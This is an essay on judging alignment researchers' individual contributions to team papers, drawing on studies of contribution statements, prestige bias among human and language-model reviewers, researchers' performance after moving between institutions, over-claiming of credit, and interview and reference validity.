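Research on science more widely offers some indirect evidence that contribution statements are accurate. Xu and colleagues took statements from four journals (*PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*) and looked at which of the 25 most common activities tended to go together. Verbs such as "conceive", "design", "supervise" and "write" formed one cluster, which they called leading. "Collect", "perform" and "analyze" fell into direct support, and "comment", "discuss" and "edit" into indirect support. About 40% of authors had done at least some leading work. These clusters, and the links with byline position, would be unlikely if people had filled in the statements at random. But the researchers assumed the statements were accurate, so their study can't be used to estimate how often authors misdescribe their work.

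They also tested how well one can guess a role without a contribution statement. Their machine learning model used clues such as an author's career age, citations and number of earlier papers. Of the authors it classed as leading, 79% had reported leading work, and it identified 79% of all those who had. Anyone assessing junior researchers should still be wary of it, because a model that relies on seniority will probably tend to miss newcomers who led the work. Readers who glance at a byline and credit the famous names are making the same guess with less care.

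A more detailed contribution statement can cause more people to be counted as leaders. The constitutional training paper credits between seven and nine of its 51 authors, or at most 18%, with verbs that Xu and colleagues count as leading. The sparse-autoencoder paper does so for about 14 of 26, or 54%. Larger teams generally have a smaller share of leaders, so some of this gap may be real. But Templeton and colleagues also divided their paper into sections and named the writers and coordinators of each one. If Bai and colleagues had done the same, their share of leaders would probably have risen without any change in the work, so it's safer to compare people within one statement than across two.

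### When a model did part of the work

AI models did some of the work in these papers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors judge which answers were better, and thanked them by name. Nine months later, Bai and colleagues used a model to judge harm instead. Templeton and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to rate, on a four-point scale, how well a description of a feature fitted the text that activated it. They also used Claude to generate datasets and prompts for finding features.

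When these papers credit a model's work to anyone, they credit the person who assigned it. For example, Templeton and colleagues name the author who developed the use of Claude to generate datasets and the one who ran the automated ratings. That seems right when a model is used to take measurements or produce data. The human skill lies in writing good instructions and checking the output, and the paper describes the procedure in enough detail for readers to judge it.

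Contribution statements work less well for code and prose. "Implemented a scalable shuffle" used to imply that someone could write fast, reliable software for very large datasets. If a model wrote most of the code, the same phrase may mean that the person specified the task well, spotted the errors and knew when the result was good enough. Those abilities are valuable too, and perhaps closer to what employers now want, judging by the MATS Research interviews. It could also mean that the person accepted whatever the model produced and was lucky, and the statement would read the same in all three cases.

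None of the contribution statements discussed here has a place for work done by a model. The one in *Circuit Tracing* has headings for methodology, infrastructure, the interactive interface, case studies, writing, and support and leadership, but not for code or text produced by a model. A useful entry would list which parts of the software a model wrote, who reviewed them, and which tests they had to pass. It would also say whether a person or a model proposed the experiment and who decided to run it.

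If everyone on a team uses the same model, the model's help improves the paper without distinguishing between the authors, so it counts as part of the lab effect. Some of that advantage may disappear when someone leaves, especially if the lab gives staff models or computing budgets that outsiders can't get. A funder considering a grant to someone from such a team should ask which tools the work depended on and whether the grant would pay for comparable ones.

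## How lab names and senior co-authors sway judgement

Assessors can learn little from a byline about who did what, so they tend to rely on the names they recognise, such as the lab's or a senior co-author's. Several experiments have measured how much a name changes people's opinion of the same work.

### The same work under different names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effect. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review a finance paper by two of the team, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations and an early-career researcher with 42. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations didn't name an author. The manuscript they then received named only the laureate, only the early-career researcher or nobody.

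| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Laureate | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Both authors worked at the same university, so its prestige can't explain the gap. The reviews were anonymous, so reviewers couldn't hope to please the laureate by being kind. Those who saw his name even rated the figures and tables more highly.

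The experiment used one manuscript and an extreme contrast in fame, and two applicants from AI labs will rarely differ that much. The evidence is also stronger for a fame bonus than for an obscurity penalty. In another part of the experiment, some invitations named the novice, and the reviewers who accepted them were more lenient. Among those reviewers, the novice's version no longer did significantly worse than the anonymous one, while the laureate's kept a clear advantage.

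A computer-science conference gives a closer comparison with AI labs, because many of its papers came from companies. For *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the conference's reviewers into a group that could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and a group that couldn't (double-blind review). Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviewers from each group.

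The researchers then tested what predicted a positive score from reviewers who could see the names, after adjusting for the scores from those who couldn't. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63, an author from one of the top 50 universities by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. An author from one of those companies would raise a paper's chance of a positive score from 25% to about 41%.

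The figure of 2.10 may overstate the effect of the name. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid for fewer papers (about 20 each instead of 25) and favoured those from top institutions. The company papers may therefore have gone to keener reviewers. The blinded reviewers' scores are also a rough measure of quality, since the correlation between two blinded reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38. If the companies' papers were better, some of the apparent effect of the name would be due to quality that the blinded reviewers missed.

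Names can matter even when readers can easily look them up. Anyone can submit a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that develops technical standards for the internet. Between 2000 and 2003, its staff sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." in the emails announcing new proposals, mostly when they were busy before a meeting, though each proposal's front page still listed every author. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) compared what happened when the missing name belonged to someone who had chaired a working group, a position rather like a journal editor's, and when it didn't.

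An earlier version of *Status, Quality, and Attention* covered 3,719 proposals that people had sent to the IETF on their own initiative. The IETF published about 5.5% of the proposals that had no chair among the authors and no names hidden behind "et al." in the email. Showing a chair's name was associated with a publication rate about 10 percentage points higher. Hiding that name removed 6.6 of those points, beyond the drop associated with hiding anyone else's. On that estimate, about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage came from having their names in the email; the figure in the published abstract is up to three-quarters. Neither fraction is precise, because only 127 of the proposals had a hidden chair. It's also unclear whether readers were responding to the chairs' rank or to their record of earlier publications, because the two tend to go together.

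Hiding names made no difference for another 1,326 drafts. Working groups had more or less commissioned many of these, and the IETF published about 47% of them. For the unsolicited proposals, showing a chair's name led to discussion on more mailing lists. This suggests names mainly affect what people bother to read carefully. If so, the effect in hiring is probably strongest when someone spends two minutes on each of 300 CVs, and weaker once four people have spent an afternoon with each finalist. An employer who can hide names at only one stage would probably benefit most from hiding them at the first.

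Other experiments have found smaller effects. Tomkins and colleagues describe one at the *American Economic Review* with 1,498 papers, in which authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well whether or not reviewers knew their identities. Those at middling institutions did better when reviewers knew. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found only weak evidence of such bias in the review of abstracts.

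*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment led by Timothy Pleskac, put 530 conference submissions through both kinds of review. Reviewers who could see names favoured more senior co-authors. The two processes agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviewers differed so much. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) quotes Pleskac as saying that variability between reviewers was by far the biggest effect, with or without names. Women and early-career applicants did slightly worse when reviewers couldn't see who they were, so anonymity doesn't reliably help these groups, as one might expect it to.

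Names may also make reviewers agree for the wrong reason. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which reviewers disagreed more about a paper when they didn't know who wrote it, though the conference experiment found little such difference. If three interviewers know that a candidate comes from a famous lab and all like the candidate's paper, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

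### Language models notice the name too

An employer might hope to avoid these biases by having a language model grade applications. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model acting as a journal's editor and reviewer would ignore affiliations. They attributed each of ten papers from the journal *PNAS* to made-up authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. With 40 author names and many repetitions, they collected 402,500 responses.

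The lesser-known universities lowered the model's quality scores by about 1% when it acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. They also raised the share of recommended rejections from 6.7% to 7.2%, but Howell and colleagues regard that result as fragile. These effects are far smaller than those of the laureate's name. However, the papers had already passed a selective journal's review, and the model seldom recommended rejecting any of them. The effect could be larger for borderline work, where a grader's opinion matters most.

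The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. The direction of the effect is better supported. Howell and colleagues cite an audit in which nine models, tested on machine-learning papers, consistently favoured highly ranked institutions, and another that found a similar result on more than 1,000 economics papers. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several recent studies in which models acting as reviewers favoured elite affiliations and prominent authors.

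Asking a model to be fair is probably not enough. Howell and colleagues cite earlier research that found such instructions unreliable, and they recommend removing the names before the model sees the text. That is easy for a CV or a research proposal, but harder for a paper. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers from the text alone, and the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until it couldn't. An alignment paper from a frontier lab would be even harder to disguise, since it often names the lab's own model on the first page.

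Howell and colleagues call the lower scores bias because they assigned the affiliations themselves to identical text, so the affiliation carried no information about the work. In real applications, it does carry information. If good work comes from some places more often, a grader who can't judge quality perfectly could make better predictions by giving some weight to where the work came from. The experiments show that names change people's judgement, but they don't settle whether the change makes it worse. In the IETF study, Simcoe and Waguespack looked for signs that it did. If readers had held chairs to a lower standard, the chairs' published proposals should have turned out less useful, but patents cited them about as often as other people's. They tentatively concluded that the names carried real information.

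### What a lab's hiring decision reveals

The case for using affiliation is that a frontier lab has already spent time and money choosing its staff. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lab, 10% of them are strong researchers, and the lab hires 20% of the strong ones and 4% of the rest.

| | Strong | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Rejected | 80 | 864 | 944 |

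Of the 56 people the lab hires, 20 (36%) are strong, so someone with the lab's name on their CV is more than three times as likely to be strong as a random applicant. An assessor who ignored the lab's name would lose useful evidence that takes no effort to collect.

Even so, almost two-thirds of the lab's employees in this example aren't strong. The lab also turned away 80 of the 100 strong applicants. A rejected applicant has an 8.5% chance of being strong, barely below the initial 10%, and the chance for someone who never applied is still 10%. Not having worked at the lab is therefore almost no evidence against a researcher, even though having worked there is decent evidence in their favor. A funder who only considers people from famous labs would miss most of the strong researchers in this pool.

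The 36% depends on the ratio between the two hiring rates, which is 5 here, and not directly on how few people the lab accepts. A lab that chose 56 applicants at random would have the same acceptance rate, but only about 10% of its staff would be strong. If the lab in the example hired 1% of the weaker applicants instead of 4%, the figure would rise to 69%. If it hired 10% of them, the figure would fall to 18%. Outsiders don't know these rates, and the lab may not know them either.

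The lab and the assessor also have to mean the same thing by "strong". If the lab hired someone to keep a computing cluster running, its decision is good evidence of engineering skill but little evidence of skill at choosing research problems. The people who apply elsewhere also aren't a random sample of the lab's staff. The lab probably tries hardest to keep its best researchers, though some of them may leave for more independence.

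### Counting the same evidence twice

An assessor who repeats a lab's test to confirm its judgement risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the lab in the example hired all the applicants who passed a particular coding test, and only them. An employer gives the same test to one of the lab's employees, who passes. Strong applicants are five times as likely to pass as the others, so the employer multiplies the odds that the employee is strong by five a second time. This moves the odds from 5:9 to 25:9 and raises the probability from 36% to 74%.

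That would be right only if, among equally strong people, those who passed once were no more likely to pass again. But the weaker people who passed may have practised that kind of puzzle for months, and they would pass again for the same reason. If everyone gets the same result every time, all the lab's employees pass the second test and the probability stays at 36%, even though the employer would feel more sure.

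Most repeated tests fall in between. If 80% of the strong employees and 60% of the others would pass again, a second pass raises the probability that an employee is strong from 36% to only about 43%. Failing the second test would instead lower it to 22%, so a repeated test can be more useful for catching mistakes than for confirming a good impression.

The employer would do better to test something that the lab didn't. Suppose 60% of strong researchers and 20% of others can pass an exercise in criticising a flawed research plan, regardless of what got them hired. This test is weaker than the original, with a ratio of 3 instead of 5, but passing it would raise the probability that a candidate is strong from 36% to about 63%, because it adds information that the lab's decision didn't contain. It helps to ask candidates what their lab's interviews covered before designing a new one.

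An employer can also double-count a lab's name without any formal test. Seeing the name on a paper makes the employer think better of the paper, as the conference reviewers seem to have done, and so of its author. Seeing the name again on the author's CV raises the employer's opinion of the author further. To count the name only once, the employer could have someone grade a research proposal or a piece of code without knowing where its author works, and record the grade before considering the affiliation. This won't work with a recognisable lab paper, so an employer who has read one should be more reluctant to give the candidate extra credit for the lab's name.

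### Working with a famous senior author

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of eminent scientists to get too much credit for their work and little-known ones too little. The *Nobel and novice* experiment is an unusually clean example because the laureate and the novice had written the paper together. However, it measured reviewers' opinions of the manuscript, not their views on which author deserved the credit. In ordinary team papers the reader sees both names, and the senior name can lead the reader to overrate or underrate the junior author.

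Some junior authors choose the question, design the experiments and write the paper, while a well-known senior author comments on drafts. Others carry out a plan that the senior author corrects every week. The byline can look the same in both cases. A reader who assumes the idea was the senior author's will underrate a junior who led the work, while one who is impressed that a famous researcher trusted the first author will overrate a junior who needed close supervision.

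The earlier formula shows how much this matters, again with a variance of 1 for lab effect and luck. All values are in standard deviations from the average researcher. Suppose the assessor knows that the senior author is at 2, knows nothing about the junior author, and then reads their joint paper, whose quality is 1.

| Junior's weight in the paper | Quality expected with an average junior | Best estimate of the junior afterwards |
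|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 above average |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Average |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.12 below average |

If the junior led, the paper is better than the senior's small part in it would predict, so an assessor's estimate of the junior should rise. If the senior led, the same paper is slightly worse than expected, so the estimate should fall. If they contributed equally, the estimate shouldn't change, whereas an equally good paper with an unknown co-author would have put the junior at 0.33 above average. An assessor should therefore give the junior less credit for a good paper when the co-author is a star. The experiments suggest that many readers do the opposite, because the star's name makes the paper look better.

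A senior author's choice to work with a junior researcher is evidence of the junior's ability, as is a lab's decision to hire them. If a senior author turns down most of the people who ask to work with them and chooses well, their junior co-authors are more likely than average to be strong. But the lab may have already hired those juniors on the same grounds, in which case that choice adds little evidence, or the senior author may have had no say in who joined the project.

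Papers with other co-authors help show how much a junior contributed beyond what the senior's supervision provided. If the senior's papers with other juniors are all about equally good and use much the same approach, supervision probably explains a lot, and a funder should hesitate before funding one of those juniors to work alone for a year. If one junior's papers stand out from the rest, that person probably added something.

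Senior applicants can benefit from their own reputations in the same way. Later IETF documents cited the chairs' published proposals more than other people's, but patents, which come mostly from outside that community, showed no clear difference, so some of the extra citations inside the IETF may have been a response to the chairs' standing. The same could easily happen in alignment research, a small field where many of the people citing a paper know its senior author. An employer could give more weight to uses of the work that took the user effort, such as an engineering team elsewhere adopting a method after its own tests.

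## How researchers perform after changing teams

A researcher who changes employer keeps their skills but gets new colleagues, computing resources, software and managers. If their work stays just as good, the old lab probably wasn't responsible for most of its quality. *Portability* is how much of a person's performance persists after they change employer or team.

Even one move can help an assessor. In the signal model, suppose the fixed advantage of working at a particular lab accounts for half of the combined variance of lab effect and luck. If a researcher writes ten papers, each with a different equal co-author, those papers remove 30% of the uncertainty about the researcher when they all come from one lab, but 43% when five come from each of two labs.

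### Analysts and surgeons

The best-known evidence on whether performance carries over to a new employer comes from finance. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) studied star security analysts, who research companies and advise investors. The stars' performance fell as soon as they switched employers and stayed lower for at least five years. It fell most for those who moved to weaker firms or moved without colleagues. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Those who joined better firms, or brought team members with them, had no significant decline. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda (2004) used data on analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

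A star's performance is likely to fall somewhat even without a move, because a star is someone who has recently done very well, and part of that is usually luck. In the signal model, someone whose solo paper is two points above average should expect the next one to be only one point above. But this decline should be the same for analysts who move with colleagues as for those who move alone, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them. Perhaps the analysts whose colleagues followed them were better to begin with, or the banks that hired whole teams invested more in them. "No significant decline" is also compatible with a small decline.

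*Hiring away star performers from competitors?* (2008), a press summary, goes too far in its headline claim that employers shouldn't bother. On this evidence, an employer with better support than the star's current firm has little to fear, and one without it could hire two or three colleagues together. A funder could likewise give a joint grant to two people who already work well as a pair, though it would still be hard to judge either of them separately.

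Surgeons who operate at several hospitals during the same period allow a cleaner comparison, because their general skill can't differ much from one hospital to the next. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, found that cardiac surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but not significantly with operations they had done elsewhere. Part of the benefit of practice seems to come from knowing a particular hospital, perhaps its staff or equipment. An alignment researcher who has spent two years with a lab's training code, and knows whom to ask when a run crashes, may have similar local knowledge, which they would lose by leaving but could rebuild elsewhere.

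Neither job is much like machine learning research. Research projects vary more than surgeries do, and people argue about which ones succeeded, while a patient's survival is a fairly clear outcome. Occupations also differ in how much a person can take to a new employer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* gives hair stylists and restaurant chefs as examples of people who can take both their expertise and their customers. Someone who writes theoretical papers on alignment is probably more like the chef than someone who tunes training runs on thousands of chips is.

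### Whether good departments find talent or create it

AI labs are more like university departments than like banks or hospitals. Researchers at elite universities publish more, either because those universities choose productive people or because they make people more productive. *Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding* raises the possibility that strong institutions attract productive researchers without increasing their output.

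Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate these explanations by studying the careers of 2,453 computer scientists at 205 departments in the United States and Canada. They paired people who had trained at similarly prestigious universities and had similar publication records, but whose faculty jobs differed in prestige. Across 194 pairs, the person with the more prestigious job wrote an average of 5.1 more papers in the first five years and gained 344 more citations. In another 359 pairs with similar jobs but different training, the person from the more prestigious university didn't write significantly more papers, though training at a prestigious university was associated with more citations.

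Individual pairs varied a lot around the averages. The person with the better job wrote more papers in only 57% of the pairs, so an assessor who guessed from their jobs which of the two would publish more would often be wrong.

Way and colleagues think that selection explains little of the gap. Among 555 recent hires, those hired by departments ranked ten places higher had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they started. Elite departments also kept their staff at about the same rate as others, so they weren't simply weeding out people who published slowly. But hiring committees also read reference letters and judge the quality of the papers, and the people they preferred might have published more anywhere. Way and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such strengths should already have shown in earlier output. That is only partly convincing, because a student's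 first few papers are a noisy measure of ability, so selection probably explains some of the 5.1 papers.

Competition for jobs can also make differences in ability look larger than they are. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* uses a model to show that, when the hiring bar is high, small differences in average productivity lead to large differences in who gets hired. For example, if productivity follows a bell curve and only people at least three standard deviations above average get jobs, graduates of a university whose average is 0.6 standard deviations higher would be about six times as likely to be hired. A frontier lab could therefore hire mostly from a few universities even if their graduates aren't much better on average than those of other universities.

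Much of an elite department's advantage in productivity seems to come from having more junior researchers. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, studied 78,802 professors at 262 US universities. Those at the most prestigious places published about twice as many papers as those at the least prestigious. Junior members of research groups were about equally productive everywhere, but professors at elite universities had more of them. In fields where professors normally publish with their groups, the most prestigious tenth had on average 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth.

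Staff can't be the whole explanation, though. Professors published 0.06 more papers a year with their groups for each step up of a tenth in prestige, but also 0.04 more without them. In computer science, the top tenth had only 13% of the funded juniors, compared with the 10% it would have had under an equal division. That was the lowest share in any of these fields. So something other than students may explain much of the gap that Way and colleagues found among computer scientists.

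Zhang and colleagues also looked at 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career, matching them on factors including field, rank, earlier output and group size. Three to four years after moving, those who had gone somewhere with more funded juniors had groups 0.9 people larger, on average, than those who had gone somewhere with fewer. A new setting can therefore change how much help a person has, but this comparison doesn't directly test whether the movers did more or better research. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater skill doesn't explain the dominance of elite researchers, but a count of papers can't establish that, and they acknowledge that they couldn't compare the papers' intellectual merit.

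Citations may depend on the setting even more than paper counts do. In *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, researchers at elite institutions had 8.5% more papers by mid-career than others but 62% more citations, before any adjustment for their networks of co-authors. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) compares foreign-trained professors in the United States with their colleagues. The foreign-trained group's lead in papers among the most-cited 1% almost vanished when they were compared with people in the same institution, field, rank and year, but about four-fifths of their lead in total papers remained. Neither result comes from people who moved, and the second comparison may hide real differences between people, because institutions hire and promote partly for highly cited work. Still,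 an employer should be slower to credit a person with a lab paper's citations than with a steady output of finished work.

Other evidence suggests that some people produce more than others throughout their careers. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) covers 320,000 late-career scientists and finds that they tended to settle early into high or low productivity and stay there. But someone who spent their whole career in well-funded departments would show the same pattern.

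### Losing a star collaborator

A researcher's team can also change without the researcher moving. Researchers normally have some say in when a collaboration ends, but not when a collaborator dies suddenly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) compared 5,267 co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who hadn't died. The output of those who lost a co-author, weighted by the citation rates of the journals, fell by about 8%. Their output on papers written without the scientist who died fell by about 5%. The loss took three or four years to become statistically clear, and the study found no sign of recovery.

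The 8% fall is reassuringly small for someone judging a star's established colleague, but a junior researcher who talks to a famous team lead every day might lose much more by leaving. The people studied were faculty members, on average more than 20 years past their last degree, and about three-quarters of them had written only one or two papers with the star. The fall was larger for those earlier in their careers, and the study left out students and postdocs who never became medical school faculty.

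The co-authors seem to have lost mainly a source of ideas. The fall was steeper for those who worked on topics close to the star's, and probably for co-authors of the most heavily cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues found no clear sign that it was steeper when the star had large grants or had sat on funding panels. People who had shared a paper with the star only when both were in the middle of the author list had no net loss. That group was small, so the result is uncertain, but it suggests that an assessor needn't discount someone's work much just because a famous name appears elsewhere on a long byline.

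A star's presence may also discourage other people. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, 2019) found that after a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field and non-collaborators published markedly more. If one lab dominates a branch of alignment research, its dominance could partly explain an outsider's short record in that branch.

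### Reading a record that includes a move

None of these studies looks at alignment researchers separately or follows people between universities, independent groups and AI companies. Way and colleagues studied the relevant discipline, but only at universities and only up to 2017. An assessor can't use their figures to predict the output of someone who leaves a frontier lab. Paper counts would also be a poor measure of performance after such a move, since a company may stop its staff from publishing their best work.

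People choose when to move, which biases comparisons of their work before and after in both directions. Someone recruited by a rival after a brilliant year will probably look worse afterwards, and someone who leaves after a failed project or a quarrel will probably look better. People also tend to accept jobs they expect to suit them, so a successful move is weaker evidence about how they'd do in a job that suits them less.

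The first papers after a move are especially misleading, because they often describe work from the old job. Way and colleagues left out the year of hiring for this reason. Alignment projects are often quicker than university research, so an assessor may not need to wait three or four years. The assessor should still check when and where the experiments were done.

It also matters whether the person gained or lost resources by moving. Suppose half of all candidates are strong. Of those who move somewhere with fewer resources, 50% of the strong ones and 10% of the others keep up the quality of their work. Of those who move somewhere with more resources, 90% of the strong ones and 60% of the others do. With these invented figures, the chance that a candidate is strong would be:

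| Move | Work stays good | Work gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| To fewer resources | 83% | 36% |
| To more resources | 60% | 20% |

Good work should therefore raise an assessor's opinion of a researcher only a little if the researcher has moved to a richer lab, but a lot if they have left a frontier lab for a three-person non-profit.

To tell which kind of move it was, the assessor has to know what the earlier work needed. Suppose a candidate used features from a sparse autoencoder to steer a company's model. The work may have needed access to the model's internal activity, a large computing budget, an engineer to maintain the training code and a colleague who suggested which features to try. The assessor can ask the candidate which of these the new post will supply. Someone with a small grant could probably repeat the steering experiments on a small public model, but couldn't train an autoencoder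 with 34 million features. The grant might pay for more computing, or the candidate might pick a project that needs less. Replacing the colleague would be harder, so a funder should find out how much the candidate relied on that person before paying for a year of solo work.

The most useful record shows the same kind of contribution on at least two teams with few members in common. If someone designed good evaluations at a university and then again at a company, the skill is probably their own. Someone who was a good engineer on one team and had good ideas on another may be versatile, but the assessor has seen each skill in only one setting. Many alignment researchers have worked on only one team, and that shouldn't count against them. An assessor could ask them what they would do differently if repeating their best project with a tenth of the computing power and none of the same colleagues.

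## What candidates and referees say

An assessor who can't tell from a paper what a candidate did can ask the candidate and their colleagues. The candidate remembers which experiments they designed and which arguments they lost, and some of their colleagues do too. But people tend to overestimate their share of joint work, and candidates usually choose their own referees.

### Why honest people claim too much

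When team members each estimate their own share of the work, the estimates often add up to more than 100%, which psychologists call over-claiming. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016, *Many hands make overlooked work*) ran two field studies and two experiments and found that over-claiming increases with group size. The table gives the totals from three of these four studies, as Schroeder (2017) reports them in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*.

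| Who made the claims | Smaller groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of psychology articles | 205% (three authors) | 261% (six authors) |
| Museum visitors in a handgrip contest | 104% (three people) | 114% (six people) |
| Online panellists remembering a past group | 141% | 171% |

In the remaining study, MBA study groups of eight or more claimed over 140%.

The psychology authors are the most like alignment researchers, but their totals are the least certain. The researchers had to impute the first authors' claims, and an earlier analysis of the same data put the average total at 140%. The handgrip contest is the cleanest test. It randomly assigned 339 visitors to teams of three or six, so boastful people couldn't choose the bigger teams, and a counter recorded how often each person squeezed. Few people's self-esteem depends on their grip, yet the larger teams over-claimed more.

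None of these studies reports a figure for teams as large as 25. If each of 25 authors claimed just 10%, the claims would add up to 250%. An assessor who believed such claims would also greatly overestimate how much the paper reveals about a candidate. By the earlier formula, if someone with a weight of 0.12 claims 0.3, the paper seems to remove 8% of the uncertainty about them but actually removes about 1.4%.

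Much over-claiming is honest, though some people exaggerate on purpose. UCLA Anderson Review's *Overclaiming credit* attributes it partly to information, because people know how hard they worked but are less sure about everyone else. They also tend to lump their colleagues together as "the others". When asked what percentage of the work they did, they seem to judge how much they did in absolute terms instead. Someone who spent four exhausting months on a project may sincerely feel responsible for a third of it, without considering how hard the 24 other people worked.

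People also overestimate their share of the blame. In a 1979 study that Schroeder describes, husbands and wives overestimated their share of starting arguments and making messes, as well as their share of the chores. So a candidate who takes all the blame for a failed experiment may be as unreliable as one who takes all the credit for a successful one.

Supervisors are especially prone to overstating their contributions. In a series of word-search contests, some teams had a manager who coordinated or encouraged them, and others had an observer who only watched. The managers thought their teams would have done significantly worse without them, but the teams with observers found about as many words. Team members mostly agreed about what the searchers had contributed but disagreed about what the managers had.

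### Four questions about a team paper

People tend to over-claim when asked for percentages, so an interviewer should ask about particular events. Suppose a contribution statement lists the candidate among eight people who searched a model for features related to deception. The interviewer could begin by asking who the other seven were and what each of them did. In one study that Schroeder cites, the shares of a task that Harvard students claimed added up to 107% when they first drew pictures of their collaborators, compared with 143% otherwise. Just listing teammates' names also helps. The answer also gives the interviewer people to check with later.

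An interviewer can ask the candidate, "Which decision was yours?" A useful answer names an alternative the team could have chosen. For example, the candidate might have insisted on testing features with text that mentions deception but isn't deceptive, in case a feature was only responding to the word. A fluent summary of the team's method is much weaker evidence, because anyone who has read the paper could give one. The interviewer can then ask what the candidate knew at the time and what would have changed their mind.

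A useful question for the candidate is "What failed?" Papers leave out most failures, so the candidate can't take the answer from the published text. The answer may also show whether the candidate knows when to stop, which is part of research taste. If the candidate says nothing failed, the tasks were probably easy or the candidate's memory is selective.

**What would have happened without you?** The managers in the word-search contests answered almost exactly this question and got it wrong. It works better if it also asks who would have taken over and how much later the result would have arrived. "Maria would have done it a week later" suggests that the candidate added little to that project but is honest.

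**Who would disagree with your account?** Most joint projects include at least one dispute about who thought of what. A candidate who can describe a colleague's version fairly is more believable, and that colleague may be worth calling.

Some candidates say "we" throughout. Schroeder reports that groups often think people who claim too little credit are dishonest, and dislike them even more than people who share credit equally. Interviewers could easily react the same way and mark down someone who is only being polite. They should ask who "we" means before scoring the candidate.

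### What structure adds to an interview

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a scale fixed in advance, while an unstructured interview follows the conversation. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the latest estimates of how well each kind predicts job performance, alongside those from an influential 1998 summary.

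| | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | In about one setting in ten, the figure falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

In the earlier example of 100 applicants, a validity of 0.42 would put about 32 of the 50 best performers in the top 50. A validity of 0.19 would put about 28 there, and chance would put 25. Structured interviews have the highest average validity of the 25 selection measures compared, but the last column shows that a particular employer's structured interview may be much less valid than that average.

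The estimates fell mainly because earlier researchers had over-corrected for range restriction. Hiring the top half of applicants on a test cuts the spread of scores to 60% of what it was, which justifies a large correction. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way and whose scores on the new measure are nearly as spread out as those of applicants. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), the same team's original analysis, shows that the right correction in such cases is usually below 10%, far less than earlier work often applied.

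These figures cover all kinds of jobs, and it's hard to know how well they apply to alignment research. *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the findings, points out that an interview is a method employers can use to measure almost any attribute. Asking every candidate the same vague question about their passion for safety would make the interview more structured but not much more valid. Sackett and colleagues found that job-specific measures tend to do better than measures of general traits, which is a reason to ask about real research decisions.

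The four questions fit a structured interview even though every candidate worked on a different project. For "Which decision was yours?", interviewers could agree beforehand to give one point for describing only what the team did, three for explaining a choice and the alternatives, and five for also explaining what evidence would have reversed it. They should score each answer separately before comparing notes. Follow-up questions should be similar for everyone, or more likeable candidates will get more chances to improve a poor answer.

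### How well references predict research

Most organisations also ask a referee about the candidate, either by requesting a letter or by asking questions in a reference check. Sackett and colleagues give no estimate for either method, so there is no figure to compare with the 0.42 for structured interviews.

*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters correlate positively but weakly with several kinds of performance. They add some information about who will finish a degree, which depends heavily on motivation. A psychologist's blog post on the study, NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), says that letters generally add little to grades and test scores, and that the estimates are imprecise because most of the analyses drew on only five or six studies.

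Letters may be more useful for predicting research than for predicting grades, because test scores are a weak guide to research output. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of selection methods, gives correlations of only 0.07 and 0.08 between research productivity and the two main parts of the GRE, a standard American entrance test. A referee who has watched the applicant do research can therefore add more to the prediction.

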